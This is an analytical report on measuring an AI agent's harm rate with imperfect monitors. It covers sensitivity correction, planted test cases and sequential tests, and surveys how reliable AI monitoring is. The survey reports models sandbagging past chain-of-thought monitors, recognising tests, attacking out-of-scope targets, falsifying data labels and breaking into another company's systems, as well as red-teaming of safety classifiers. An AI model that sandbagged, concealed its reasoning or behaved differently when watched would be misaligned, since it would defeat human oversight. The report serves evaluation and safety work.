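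Polio in Nigeria shows how a long period without detected cases can mislead. Only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. The health service then has to notice the patient and get an adequate stool sample, and the laboratory has to find the virus. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of each step. Its central estimates imply that this route detects about 1 infection in 270 if 85 percent of patients give adequate samples, which is the official target. Sewage testing adds to that where it exists.

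By mid-2016 Nigeria had gone 23 months without detecting the virus. Nightingale and colleagues calculate that this justified an 85 percent probability that the country was free of it. In July 2016 the virus was found in four patients and four of their healthy contacts. This is consistent with the estimate, which left a 15 percent chance that the virus was still present. An earlier analysis, using data up to March 2015, gave a probability of more than 99 percent that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if the virus had survived. It had survived, but no case appeared until July 2016. That analysis accounted only crudely for imperfect surveillance, so it may well have overestimated how much the surveillance could detect.

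### False alarms

Reviewers confirmed the bank's 4 detections, so the count contained no false positives. Many dashboards show flags that nobody has checked, and in that case the monitor's specificity, the share of harmless tasks it correctly leaves alone, also matters. Because nearly all of the 20,000 tasks are harmless, a monitor with a specificity of 99.9 percent would still raise about 20 false alarms. The dashboard would then show about 24 flags, which looks slightly worse than the forecast even if the agent took only 4 harmful actions.

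Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come from harmful tasks that the monitor catches and from harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If *f* is the share of tasks flagged and *c* is the specificity, then

*f* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for AI systems that grade other AI systems, gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

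*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With 24 flags, *f* is 0.0012. At 99.9 percent specificity and 50 percent sensitivity, *p* is 0.0002 / 0.499, or about 0.0004. That is 8 harmful actions in 20,000 tasks, the same estimate as before.

A small error in the specificity would change the estimate a lot. If the specificity is 99.95 percent, only 10 of the 24 flags are false and the estimate rises from 8 harmful actions to 28. If it is 99.88 percent, all 24 are false and the estimate is zero. A slightly lower specificity would make the estimate negative. To measure specificity this precisely, the bank would have to check tens of thousands of harmless tasks, so it would be easier to have someone read the 24 flags.

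Low sensitivity makes the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is small, which happens when a monitor flags harmful tasks at only a slightly higher rate than harmless ones. At 20 percent sensitivity, each false alarm that the bank mistakes for a harmful action adds about five harmful actions to the estimate.

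Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same arithmetic at the image-sharing company Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use an AI model to estimate what share of views are of content that breaks the rules. When that share is 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means that about half of the apparent violations are false. They concentrate on reducing false positives because these can inflate the measured rate many times over, while missed violations can at most reduce it to zero.

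Following up every flag removes most of this difficulty, which is why, as Meletis and colleagues note, vets usually treat specificity as perfect when a disease is rare. But a reviewer can also dismiss a correct flag. If the bank's classifier flags 60 percent of harmful actions and its reviewers recognise five in six of those, the sensitivity of the whole monitor is 50 percent. To estimate how many harmful actions occurred, the bank divides the number its reviewers confirmed by this sensitivity, which it can measure only by testing the classifier and the reviewers together.

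### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

Planting harmful actions on dummy accounts is the most direct test of the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor catches 25 of 50, the best estimate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 36 to 64 percent.

This range is wide, but it adds little to the uncertainty about the number of harmful actions. In a rough calculation, combining it with the uncertainty in the count widens the interval from 2–20.5 to 2–21. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 4 detections, so planting 400 cases instead of 50 would hardly narrow the interval.

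The bank should not treat a perfect score as proof that the monitor catches every event. If the monitor catches all 20 planted cases, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a sensitivity of at least 86 percent. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to ratings of AI systems, includes this uncertainty in the final interval even when the test cases produced no misses.

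A more serious problem is that planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, and planting more of them does not correct this. The staff who write them tend to think of the same harms as the monitor's designers. A planted case is often a single, plainly wrong action, such as a refund to a stranger, while a real one may be several steps that each look innocent. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the dummy accounts. If the bank instead hires skilled testers to write cases that are subtler than ordinary accidents, it would underestimate how much the monitor catches and overestimate the harm.

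The estimate also depends on the mix of planted cases. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of wrong refunds but only 10 percent of cases in which the agent gradually reveals a customer's details over a long conversation. If the bank plants 25 of each, the monitor will catch about 25 of the 50, which implies a sensitivity of 50 percent. But if seven in eight of the real harmful actions are gradual disclosures, the true sensitivity is 20 percent, and the bank should estimate 20 harmful actions instead of 8. Measuring sensitivity separately for each type of harm would show that the monitor misses most gradual disclosures, although the bank would still have to guess how common each type is.

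Dobi and colleagues warn that test sets assembled for convenience misstate the error rate when the riskier items are also harder to judge. They draw their test items at random from the same stream of content they are measuring. The bank could similarly have experts examine a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag, but harmful actions are too rare for a small sample to contain many. The unflagged tasks contain about 4 harmful actions if the monitor's sensitivity is 50 percent and about 16 if it is 20 percent. A sample of 2,000 would be expected to include 0.4 or 1.6 of them, respectively, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two sensitivities.

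Pinterest samples riskier items more often and weights the results to correct for this. The method increased the share of violating items in its samples 6- to 11-fold. A sixfold gain would give the bank about 2 harmful actions in one case and 10 in the other, enough to be informative. But the gain depends on a risk score that picks out the harmful actions the monitor misses, which a score from the monitor's own classifier probably wouldn't do.

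A team can also estimate sensitivity by having two people independently review the same real tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with 80 of their test conversations. One reader flagged 15 defects and the other flagged 9, 8 of which the first had also flagged. If we treat the first reader's list as a sample of the real defects, the second reader caught 8 of 15, or 53 percent. This method needs no invented cases, but it overstates sensitivity if some defects are so subtle that both readers miss them.

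### Looking at the data more than once

The bank will look at the results before task 20,000, and each look adds another chance of being misled by luck. Suppose the forecast is right and the bank tests each week's count separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent. Testing the running total raises the chance less, because successive totals share most of their data, but it still rises well above 5 percent. Repeated checks can also make the results look too good. If a team eager to loosen a safeguard checks every Friday and stops when the results look good, it will tend to stop at a lucky moment.

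Sequential methods deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole pilot stays at 5 percent. One of them, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, came into use for vaccines. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that a project at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it on weekly health records to find side effects that trials missed. It compares two explanations of the count: that the forecast is right, or that the rate of harm is higher by whatever factor fits the data best. For the bank, with a perfect monitor, it would work like this:

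1. Before the pilot, the bank fixes the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent and the length of the pilot at 20 expected detections. For those choices, Kulldorff and Silva's tables give a critical value of 3.63.
2. Each time the monitor detects a harmful action, the bank notes *k*, the number of detections so far, and *m*, the number that the forecast implied by that point.
3. If *k* is larger than *m*, the bank calculates (*m* − *k*) + *k* × ln(*k*/*m*). The result measures how much better a higher rate explains the count.
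4. If the result reaches 3.63, the bank stops and concludes that the forecast was too low. Otherwise it continues until *m* reaches 20.

After 5,000 tasks, for example, *m* is 5. The result is 3.51 with 12 detections, so the pilot continues, and 4.42 with 13, so it stops. A bank that tested only once, at that point, could have raised the alarm at 10 detections. Testing after every task requires three more.

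The monitor's sensitivity affects the test through *m*. If the monitor catches half of harmful actions, the bank should expect 10 detections in the whole pilot instead of 20, and the critical value is 3.47. After 5,000 tasks, 8 detections are then enough to stop. Lower sensitivity also weakens the test. If the agent is twice as harmful as forecast, the test detects this in 92 percent of pilots with perfect sensitivity, 69 percent with half that, and fewer than 45 percent with one fifth. The test does worse still if the bank believes its monitor is perfect when it catches only half of harmful actions. An agent twice as harmful as forecast then produces the 20 detections the bank expected, so the test raises the alarm only 5 percent of the time, as it would if nothing were wrong.

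The bank would need to adjust the test because a single harmful action in the first nine tasks would stop the pilot. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring at least three events before an alarm makes the test more likely to detect a doubled rate, and quicker on average. That minimum is sensible for small refunds, but the bank would want a separate alarm for even a single loss of someone's savings. The bank also has to allow for delays in reporting. If customers can take six weeks to notice a wrong payment, it should leave the last six weeks of tasks out of *m*. Otherwise, the expected count includes events that customers may not have noticed yet, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

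A bank deciding whether to loosen a safeguard may learn more by comparing two settings than by comparing one with a forecast. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) developed a method for canary tests, in which a software company tries a new version on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone. The bank could assign half its tasks at random to a looser filter. If the filter makes no difference, each new harmful action is equally likely to come from either half. After each one, the bank updates the odds that there is a difference, and it can stop as soon as they reach 20 to 1. If there is no difference, the chance of ever reaching those odds is at most 5 percent, however often the bank checks. If the bank starts by treating every possible split as equally likely, it can stop after 8 harmful actions that all come from the looser half, or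 after 14 from the looser half and 2 from the stricter.

The comparison works even with a poor monitor if it misses the same share of the harm in both halves, because the ratio stays the same. But the bank still can't tell from the ratio how much harm either setting causes. The monitor may also miss a larger share under the looser filter, which might let through subtler harms. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes measuring the evaluator's errors again for each version of an agent, because an update can change the agent's behaviour in ways that affect the evaluator's accuracy. The proposal rests on theory and simulation, and Lonkar has not tested it on a real agent.

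### Harm that had no chance to occur

Dividing by the monitor's sensitivity corrects for harmful actions that the monitor missed, but not for harm that had no opportunity to occur during the pilot.

The problem is clearest for rare and severe events. If the agent empties someone's savings once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing this in a pilot of 20,000 tasks is 2 percent. In a full release with 20 million tasks a year, it would happen about 20 times annually. To rule out such a rate with 95 percent confidence, the bank would need 3 million tasks without a detection if its monitor caught every event, and 15 million if it caught a fifth of them. No pilot of ordinary size could include that many tasks, so the bank has to limit the damage another way, such as by capping how much money the agent can move.

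The pilot's users may also differ from those after the full release. Kulldorff and Silva point out that drug trials can miss a danger because they exclude the people most at risk, such as the frail. Suppose the bank's pilot left out customers who need help managing their money, and these customers account for a tenth of tasks after the full release. If the agent takes 0.4 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks for everyone else but 8 per 1,000 for them, the overall rate will be 1.16 per 1,000, which is above the original forecast. Even if the pilot had included 400 tasks from these customers and the monitor had detected no harmful actions, the true rate for this group could still be as high as 15 per 1,000 at 50 percent sensitivity. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) uses simulations to show how a good overall success rate can hide systematic failure in the cases that a system's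 designers most wanted to protect. Lanotte proposes requiring enough evidence for those cases separately.

People may behave differently during a pilot too. Customers who know they are trying something new may check their statements more carefully, which makes the monitor seem more sensitive than it will be later. Reviewers may be fresher and have more time for each task. If the bank increases the number of tasks a thousandfold but only doubles its review staff, the sensitivity it measured in the pilot no longer applies.

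An AI model might also behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings indicates that it is being watched. The pilot could then be misleading even if the monitor had perfect sensitivity, because the harmful actions would begin only after the monitoring stopped. The bank could test for this by varying the visible signs of monitoring at random, keeping a hidden monitor running throughout, and comparing the results. This would reveal the difference only if the model could not detect the hidden monitor.

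Lanotte states that applying a statistical result to future operation also requires assuming that conditions will remain stable. The bank can't test this assumption before the full release, so it has to keep counting harmful actions and planting test cases as the number of users grows.

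## How reliable the monitoring of AI systems is

AI developers monitor their systems in several ways, and each detects some harms much better than others. Classifiers check requests and answers. Other AI models read a system's reasoning or watch its actions. People read samples of conversations, and users and outsiders report problems. Developers have published more about the error rates of these monitors since 2025, but most figures come from testing one monitor on one set of cases, so the bank can't assume that any of them matches the sensitivity of its own monitor.

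### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier checks the text that passes between the user and the model, and can stop an answer before it reaches the user. It has no access to what the user does with the answer. It may also fail to connect several requests that look harmless separately, especially if they come from different accounts.

Anthropic has tested one such system at length, on Claude models and requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute, checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then uses the two scores combined to determine whether to block the answer. In December 2025 the researchers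 ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic, where it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the figure isn't quite a false positive rate, and it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that the system misses.

Anthropic had testers attack the system to find out what it misses. They looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one method that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight.

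Testers had found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against an earlier generation of the system. At that rate, they would have expected to find three or four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but a single success is weak evidence of how much stronger. Results also depend on the testers' skill. The testers whom Anthropic paid for discoveries found no method that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version, but testers outside that programme with more expertise succeeded, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

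SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came closer to measuring sensitivity when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards together refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and allowed 95.3 percent of harmless ones. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 66.2 percent of the harmful requests and allowed 99 percent of the harmless ones, so OpenAI gained sensitivity partly by accepting more false positives.

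SecureBio's refusal rate for harmless requests is almost a hundred times Anthropic's 0.05 percent, but the two are not comparable. SecureBio presumably chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, whereas most requests to Claude have nothing to do with weapons. The bank could be misled in the same way. If most of its customers ask about their balances, its filter could block half of the legitimate questions about fraud and still have a very low overall refusal rate.

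### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning for signs of an intention that the actions alone would not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the monitoring might be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

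The monitor misses whatever the model does not write down, and Astra writes down less than Sol. OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only the model's reasoning, one that saw only its actions and answers, and one that saw everything. In each test, the model did a task and the monitor answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had influenced the result. OpenAI then checked the monitor's answer against what had happened.

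The monitor given only reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, and sometimes empty, so it often left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it persisted in two tests because OpenAI's planted change had shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning justified them in some other way. The monitor given everything also did worse with Astra at most lengths. The monitor given only actions did better with Astra, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, Astra leaked confidential figures as successfully as Sol did, and the monitor caught it more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

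In those tests, OpenAI did not encourage the model to avoid detection. In others, it instructed Astra to do something forbidden, and sometimes also to avoid detection. The table gives the share of cases that each monitor caught.

| What OpenAI instructed Astra to do | Monitor | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a system outside its task, with no mention of a monitor | Reasoning only | 100 percent |
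| Attack a system outside its task | Everything | 100 percent |
| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection | Reasoning only | Below 11 percent |
| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge | First layer of OpenAI's working monitor | Close to zero |
| Fail coding tasks, with no instruction to avoid detection | First layer of OpenAI's working monitor | Below 50 percent |
| Fail coding tasks and avoid detection | First layer of OpenAI's working monitor | 2.1 percent |

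A model's actions show obvious traces when it attacks a computer system, but not when it deliberately fails a task, which researchers call sandbagging. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. A developer who relies on knowledge questions to decide how many safeguards a model needs could therefore choose too few. Sol's reasoning did reveal its sandbagging, and the monitor caught nearly 100 percent of the knowledge questions it deliberately failed, even when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

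Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a similar difference. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and it did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

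OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide the reasoning that a complex task requires. When OpenAI told it to solve long maths problems in secret while doing a coding task, the monitor that saw everything detected this every time. But this is less reassuring if each new model can do more without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. OpenAI concedes that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour, and promises not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well.

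OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly, which matters because training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty by behaving better or by leaving out whatever the monitor objects to, and the number of objections falls in both cases. If the bank trained its agent on its reviewers' findings, it would need another monitor that played no part in the training to tell whether the agent had improved.

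### Monitors of actions

An action monitor checks an agent's commands and their results, so it can catch the agent deleting files even when the agent's reasoning is blank. But it may not be able to tell whether the user wanted the files deleted. OpenAI uses a model to review some of its agents' commands before they run, and found that this reviewer was somewhat less reliable when it was unclear what the user had authorised. OpenAI used only 30 invented cases for each type of harm, so even a perfect score on one type would show only that the sensitivity was above about 90 percent.

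With Astra's release, OpenAI extended its monitoring of actions beyond its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the monitoring would cover all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and that this would take significant computing power. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions together and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

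OpenAI was willing to release Astra, which is harder to monitor than Sol, partly because Astra seemed to misbehave less. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how each model would have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious cases and only 37 percent of Astra's, the two models would actually have had about the same number of serious cases.

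That is probably not the whole explanation, since Astra also did better in tests that depended on its actions. It tried to get around explicit warnings in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. But nobody can tell from the flags how much better Astra is without knowing how sensitive the monitor is to each model, which is why Lonkar proposed measuring an evaluator's errors again after every update. If the supplier replaces the model behind the bank's agent, the bank should plant new test cases before comparing the old and new counts.

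### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. In the simulated Codex tasks, the possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where it appeared in either model's reasoning, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that writes less reasoning can recognise a test without mentioning it.

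Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of samples. Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In one test, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

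Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting that appeared to have been given internet access by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered whether the setting was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it recognised that nothing was real, the result is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. But models can also mistake real settings for simulated ones. In earlier incidents, models from other developers described real parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond their task.

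A pilot with real customers partly avoids this problem, because a model has less reason to think it is being tested. The problem remains with the bank's planted cases. If the agent recognises the dummy accounts and behaves especially well on them, the bank will learn how well its reviewers detect planted harm but may learn nothing about how often the agent causes harm.

### Samples and complaints

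Human reviewers can notice harms that nobody thought to list in advance, and can often tell from context whether an action was reasonable. In one OpenAI test, researchers read the cases that a monitor seemed to have missed and found that most of these apparent misses were due to faults in the test.

The main weakness of sampling is that people can read only a small share of the traffic. If the bank's reviewers read a random 1,000 of the pilot's 20,000 tasks and recognise half of the harmful actions in them, they will find on average only 2.5 percent of the pilot's harmful actions. But because the bank knows how it chose the sample, it can scale up the result without guessing which tasks the reviewers were likely to see.

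Users and outsiders see consequences that may never appear in the operator's records, such as a payment that reached the wrong person. However, they report a problem only if they notice it, connect it with the system and think it is worth reporting. Their reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is. OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users reported factual errors, but warns that error rates in those conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

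The bank could estimate how many victims complain by comparing complaints with its reviewers' findings, much as Zhang and colleagues compared two readers. This estimate would probably also be too high, because an error obvious to a reviewer is often obvious to the customer.

### Harm discovered late

A monitor can detect a harmful event too late to limit the damage. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

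Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the weakness was where OpenAI applied its safeguards, and high sensitivity measured on those products would have been irrelevant to the test. OpenAI later paused some training and now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including in tests and training.

The bank should record how long each detection takes as well as how many events it detects, because sensitivity does not include the cost of delay. Suppose a fault makes the bank's agent send ten wrong refunds a day, averaging $150 each. The bank loses $1,500 if it discovers the fault after one day and $13,500 if it takes nine days, but its monitor could have the same sensitivity in both cases.

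Astra's monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Ranking can add further delay, because OpenAI's internal system ranks problems by urgency and calls the security team at once only for the most urgent. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor that saw everything missed almost none of the sabotage. But in the working system, Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority ranking, so a person might not have looked at the problem until much later.

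### Conversations without records

Some misuse can be seen only by comparing many requests, so a monitor needs stored records. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page, says the company keeps conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days and that automated systems check them for harmful content. The company then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. If one of the bank's customers noticed a wrong payment after six weeks, a supplier that deletes conversations after 30 days might no longer have the one that caused it.

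Many business customers want their conversations kept for less time, or not at all. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies complained the 30-day retention rule made it hard to use these models with sensitive information. Anthropic responded by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. Anthropic's automated systems will still monitor for misuse, but customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers will also set their own retention periods. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets some customers use several of these models for internal business without retention. Classifiers still check those requests as they arrive, but nobody can look for patterns across them later.

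The new system could give Anthropic much of the information it would otherwise lose. The amount will depend on how long customers keep the data and whether investigators can access it after an incident. A customer who is misusing the model would have the strongest reason to choose a short retention period.

Technical limits also leave gaps in monitoring. OpenAI does not apply Astra's new monitor to one of its older programming interfaces, which doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through a newer interface contain nothing that links them to each other. The monitor can check those requests and raise an alert, but it can't reconstruct the whole conversation or pause it automatically.

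Suppose a quarter of the bank's tasks leave no record. Increasing the bank's estimate of harmful actions by a third would account for them only if harm is equally common in recorded and unrecorded tasks. That is doubtful when customers choose whether to be recorded, because those who refuse may have more sensitive business or something to hide.

### Random misses and blind spots

A longer pilot can make up for some of these failures, such as random misses. Suppose the bank's monitor has a 50 percent chance of catching each wrong refund, whatever its details. If it detects none, extending the pilot from 20,000 tasks to 200,000 lowers the upper limit on the true rate of wrong refunds from 0.3 per 1,000 tasks to 0.03.

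Suppose the monitor never detects gradual disclosures of a customer's details. It would report none in 20,000 tasks or in 200,000, whether the agent made none or hundreds. If the agent was making them, a longer pilot would produce more undetected disclosures, and the bank might become more confident as they accumulated. People who know what to look for can find such failures in a small random sample of conversations, even when a monitor that checks every conversation misses them.

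A monitor's overall sensitivity does not show whether its misses are random or come from blind spots. If the bank plants 50 cases and the monitor catches 25, it may have had an even chance of catching each one, or it may always catch those 25 and always miss the rest. The bank can find out by planting each case four times, with different names and amounts and, where people do the checking, different reviewers. If the misses are random, the monitor will miss about three of the 50 cases all four times. If they come from blind spots, it will miss the same 25 every time, and the bank can examine what those cases have in common. This test covers only the harms that somebody thought to plant.

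Adding a second monitor helps if it catches harmful actions that the first misses. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of harmful actions will together miss 4 percent if their misses are unrelated, but still 20 percent if they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a separate classifier were less alike than the errors of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. For the bank, checking where refunds went would probably reveal more than adding a second classifier that reads the same conversations as the first.

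## Choosing whether to loosen, hold or tighten

Even with a good estimate of how much harm its agent does, the bank must weigh what it would gain from changing a safeguard if it were right against what it would lose if it were wrong. Suppose an employee has to give approval before the agent can cancel a regular payment. The bank switches this check off for a pilot of 3,000 tasks, then considers switching it off for all customers. That would save $100,000 in staff time (the benefit *B*). But if the agent is dangerous, the bank would lose $2 million before it noticed the problem and restored the check (the loss *L*).

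If *p* is the probability that the agent is dangerous, loosening gains the bank *B* − *p* × *L* on average, and holding leaves it where it was. The bank should therefore loosen only if

*p* < *B* / *L*

Here *L* is 20 times *B*, so *p* has to be below 5 percent. The same comparison applies to tightening. A new safeguard that costs $100,000 and would prevent a $2 million loss is worth adding if *p* is above 5 percent.

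Before the pilot, the bank puts the probability of danger at 30 percent. By its definition, a dangerous agent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a safe one in 1 of every 20,000. The monitor then finds nothing in 3,000 tasks. If the monitor is perfect, a dangerous agent had a 5.0 percent chance of producing that result and a safe agent had an 86.1 percent chance. Bayes' rule gives

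*p* = (0.3 × 0.050) / (0.3 × 0.050 + 0.7 × 0.861) = 0.024

With a weaker monitor, the same clean pilot is worth less, because a dangerous agent is more likely to get through it unnoticed.

| Sensitivity | Chance of no detections if dangerous | Chance of no detections if safe | Probability of danger after the pilot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 5 percent | 86 percent | 2.4 percent | Loosen |
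| 50 percent | 22 percent | 93 percent | 9.3 percent | Hold |
| 20 percent | 55 percent | 97 percent | 19.5 percent | Hold |

The choice changes at a monitor sensitivity of about 74 percent. It also depends on the initial estimate of 30 percent, a judgement that other people at the bank may dispute. The bank should loosen with a perfect monitor if its initial estimate was below 48 percent, but with a monitor that catches half of harmful actions, only if the estimate was below 18 percent. If everyone's estimate lies between 20 and 45 percent, they can stop debating it and measure the monitor's sensitivity instead.

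### Running the pilot for longer

Doubling the pilot to 6,000 tasks would bring *p* back down to 2.4 percent with the weaker monitor, provided that it still detects nothing and that its misses are random. A longer pilot does not solve the problem of blind spots. Suppose the monitor is equally likely to catch every harmful cancellation or to catch none, because the agent's mistakes are a kind nobody thought to look for. Then *p* is 19 percent after 3,000 tasks and 20 percent after 6,000, and it never falls below 19 percent however long the pilot runs. It eventually rises because even a safe agent would by then have made a harmful cancellation that a working monitor would catch.

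A similar limit appears in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which deals with software that shuts down nuclear reactors. If the software might be free of faults, an assessor who suspects that test results are not independent becomes more confident with each failure-free test, but only up to a ceiling. The stronger the suspicion, the lower the ceiling. If the software cannot be free of faults, a very long run of failure-free tests can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence.

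If misses are random, the bank can calculate what an extension is worth. With the weaker monitor, it has an 86 percent chance of completing another 3,000 tasks without a detection, in which case it would loosen the safeguards and gain about $52,000 on average. If the monitor did detect something, the bank would hold and gain nothing. The extension is therefore worth up to about $45,000 (86 percent of $52,000), and the bank should run it if it costs less than that. Reviewers could instead reread the first 3,000 tasks. If they caught everything the first review missed, the bank would learn as much as from the extension without exposing any more customers.

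The rule compares loosening now with never loosening, so waiting can be better even when *p* is below the threshold. When *p* is 2.4 percent, the bank faces an average loss of $48,000. If it has a perfect monitor and runs 3,000 more tasks before deciding, its average gain rises from $52,000 to about $87,000. It should wait unless the delay and extra testing would cost more than the difference of about $36,000.

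### Harm that cannot be undone

The bank can restore the employee's check within minutes, so *L* includes only the harm done before then. With a poor monitor, the bank will take longer to act. Suppose it plans to restore the check at the third detection. By then, a dangerous agent will on average have taken three harmful actions if the monitor is perfect, and six if it catches half. If losses are proportional to harmful actions, the weaker monitor doubles *L* and halves the threshold to 2.5 percent. So even after a clean pilot of 6,000 tasks, the bank would only just be justified in loosening.

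Permanent harm, such as a leaked medical history, makes *L* larger. If *L* is 200 times *B* instead of 20 times, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. With a perfect monitor, the bank would then need about 4,700 clean tasks instead of 2,200, which is little extra testing for a loss ten times as large. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the monitor cannot detect this kind of harm at all, *p* never falls much below 3 percent, however many clean tasks the bank accumulates. That is too high when *L* is 200 times *B*, though the bank could tolerate it at 20 times. For permanent harms, the bank would do better to limit the damage, for instance by not giving the agent access to medical details, than to extend the pilot.

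The risk of irreversible harm also makes waiting more valuable. A bank that holds its safeguards this month can still loosen them next month, losing only a month's benefit. If it loosens them now and a customer's records leak, it can't undo the leak, whatever it learns afterwards.

### Expanding in steps

The bank can expand in stages from 3,000 tasks rather than going straight to all its customers. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, study how quickly an operator can expand a new system when all it has is a record without accidents. In their main example, driverless cars, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that the cars are as safe as the average American driver, and nobody can drive that far before launch. Bishop and his colleagues therefore aim to show something easier,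 that the system will probably get through a stated amount of further use without a mishap. Their term "confidence horizon" means the longest stretch of further use for which an operator can be confident enough of this.

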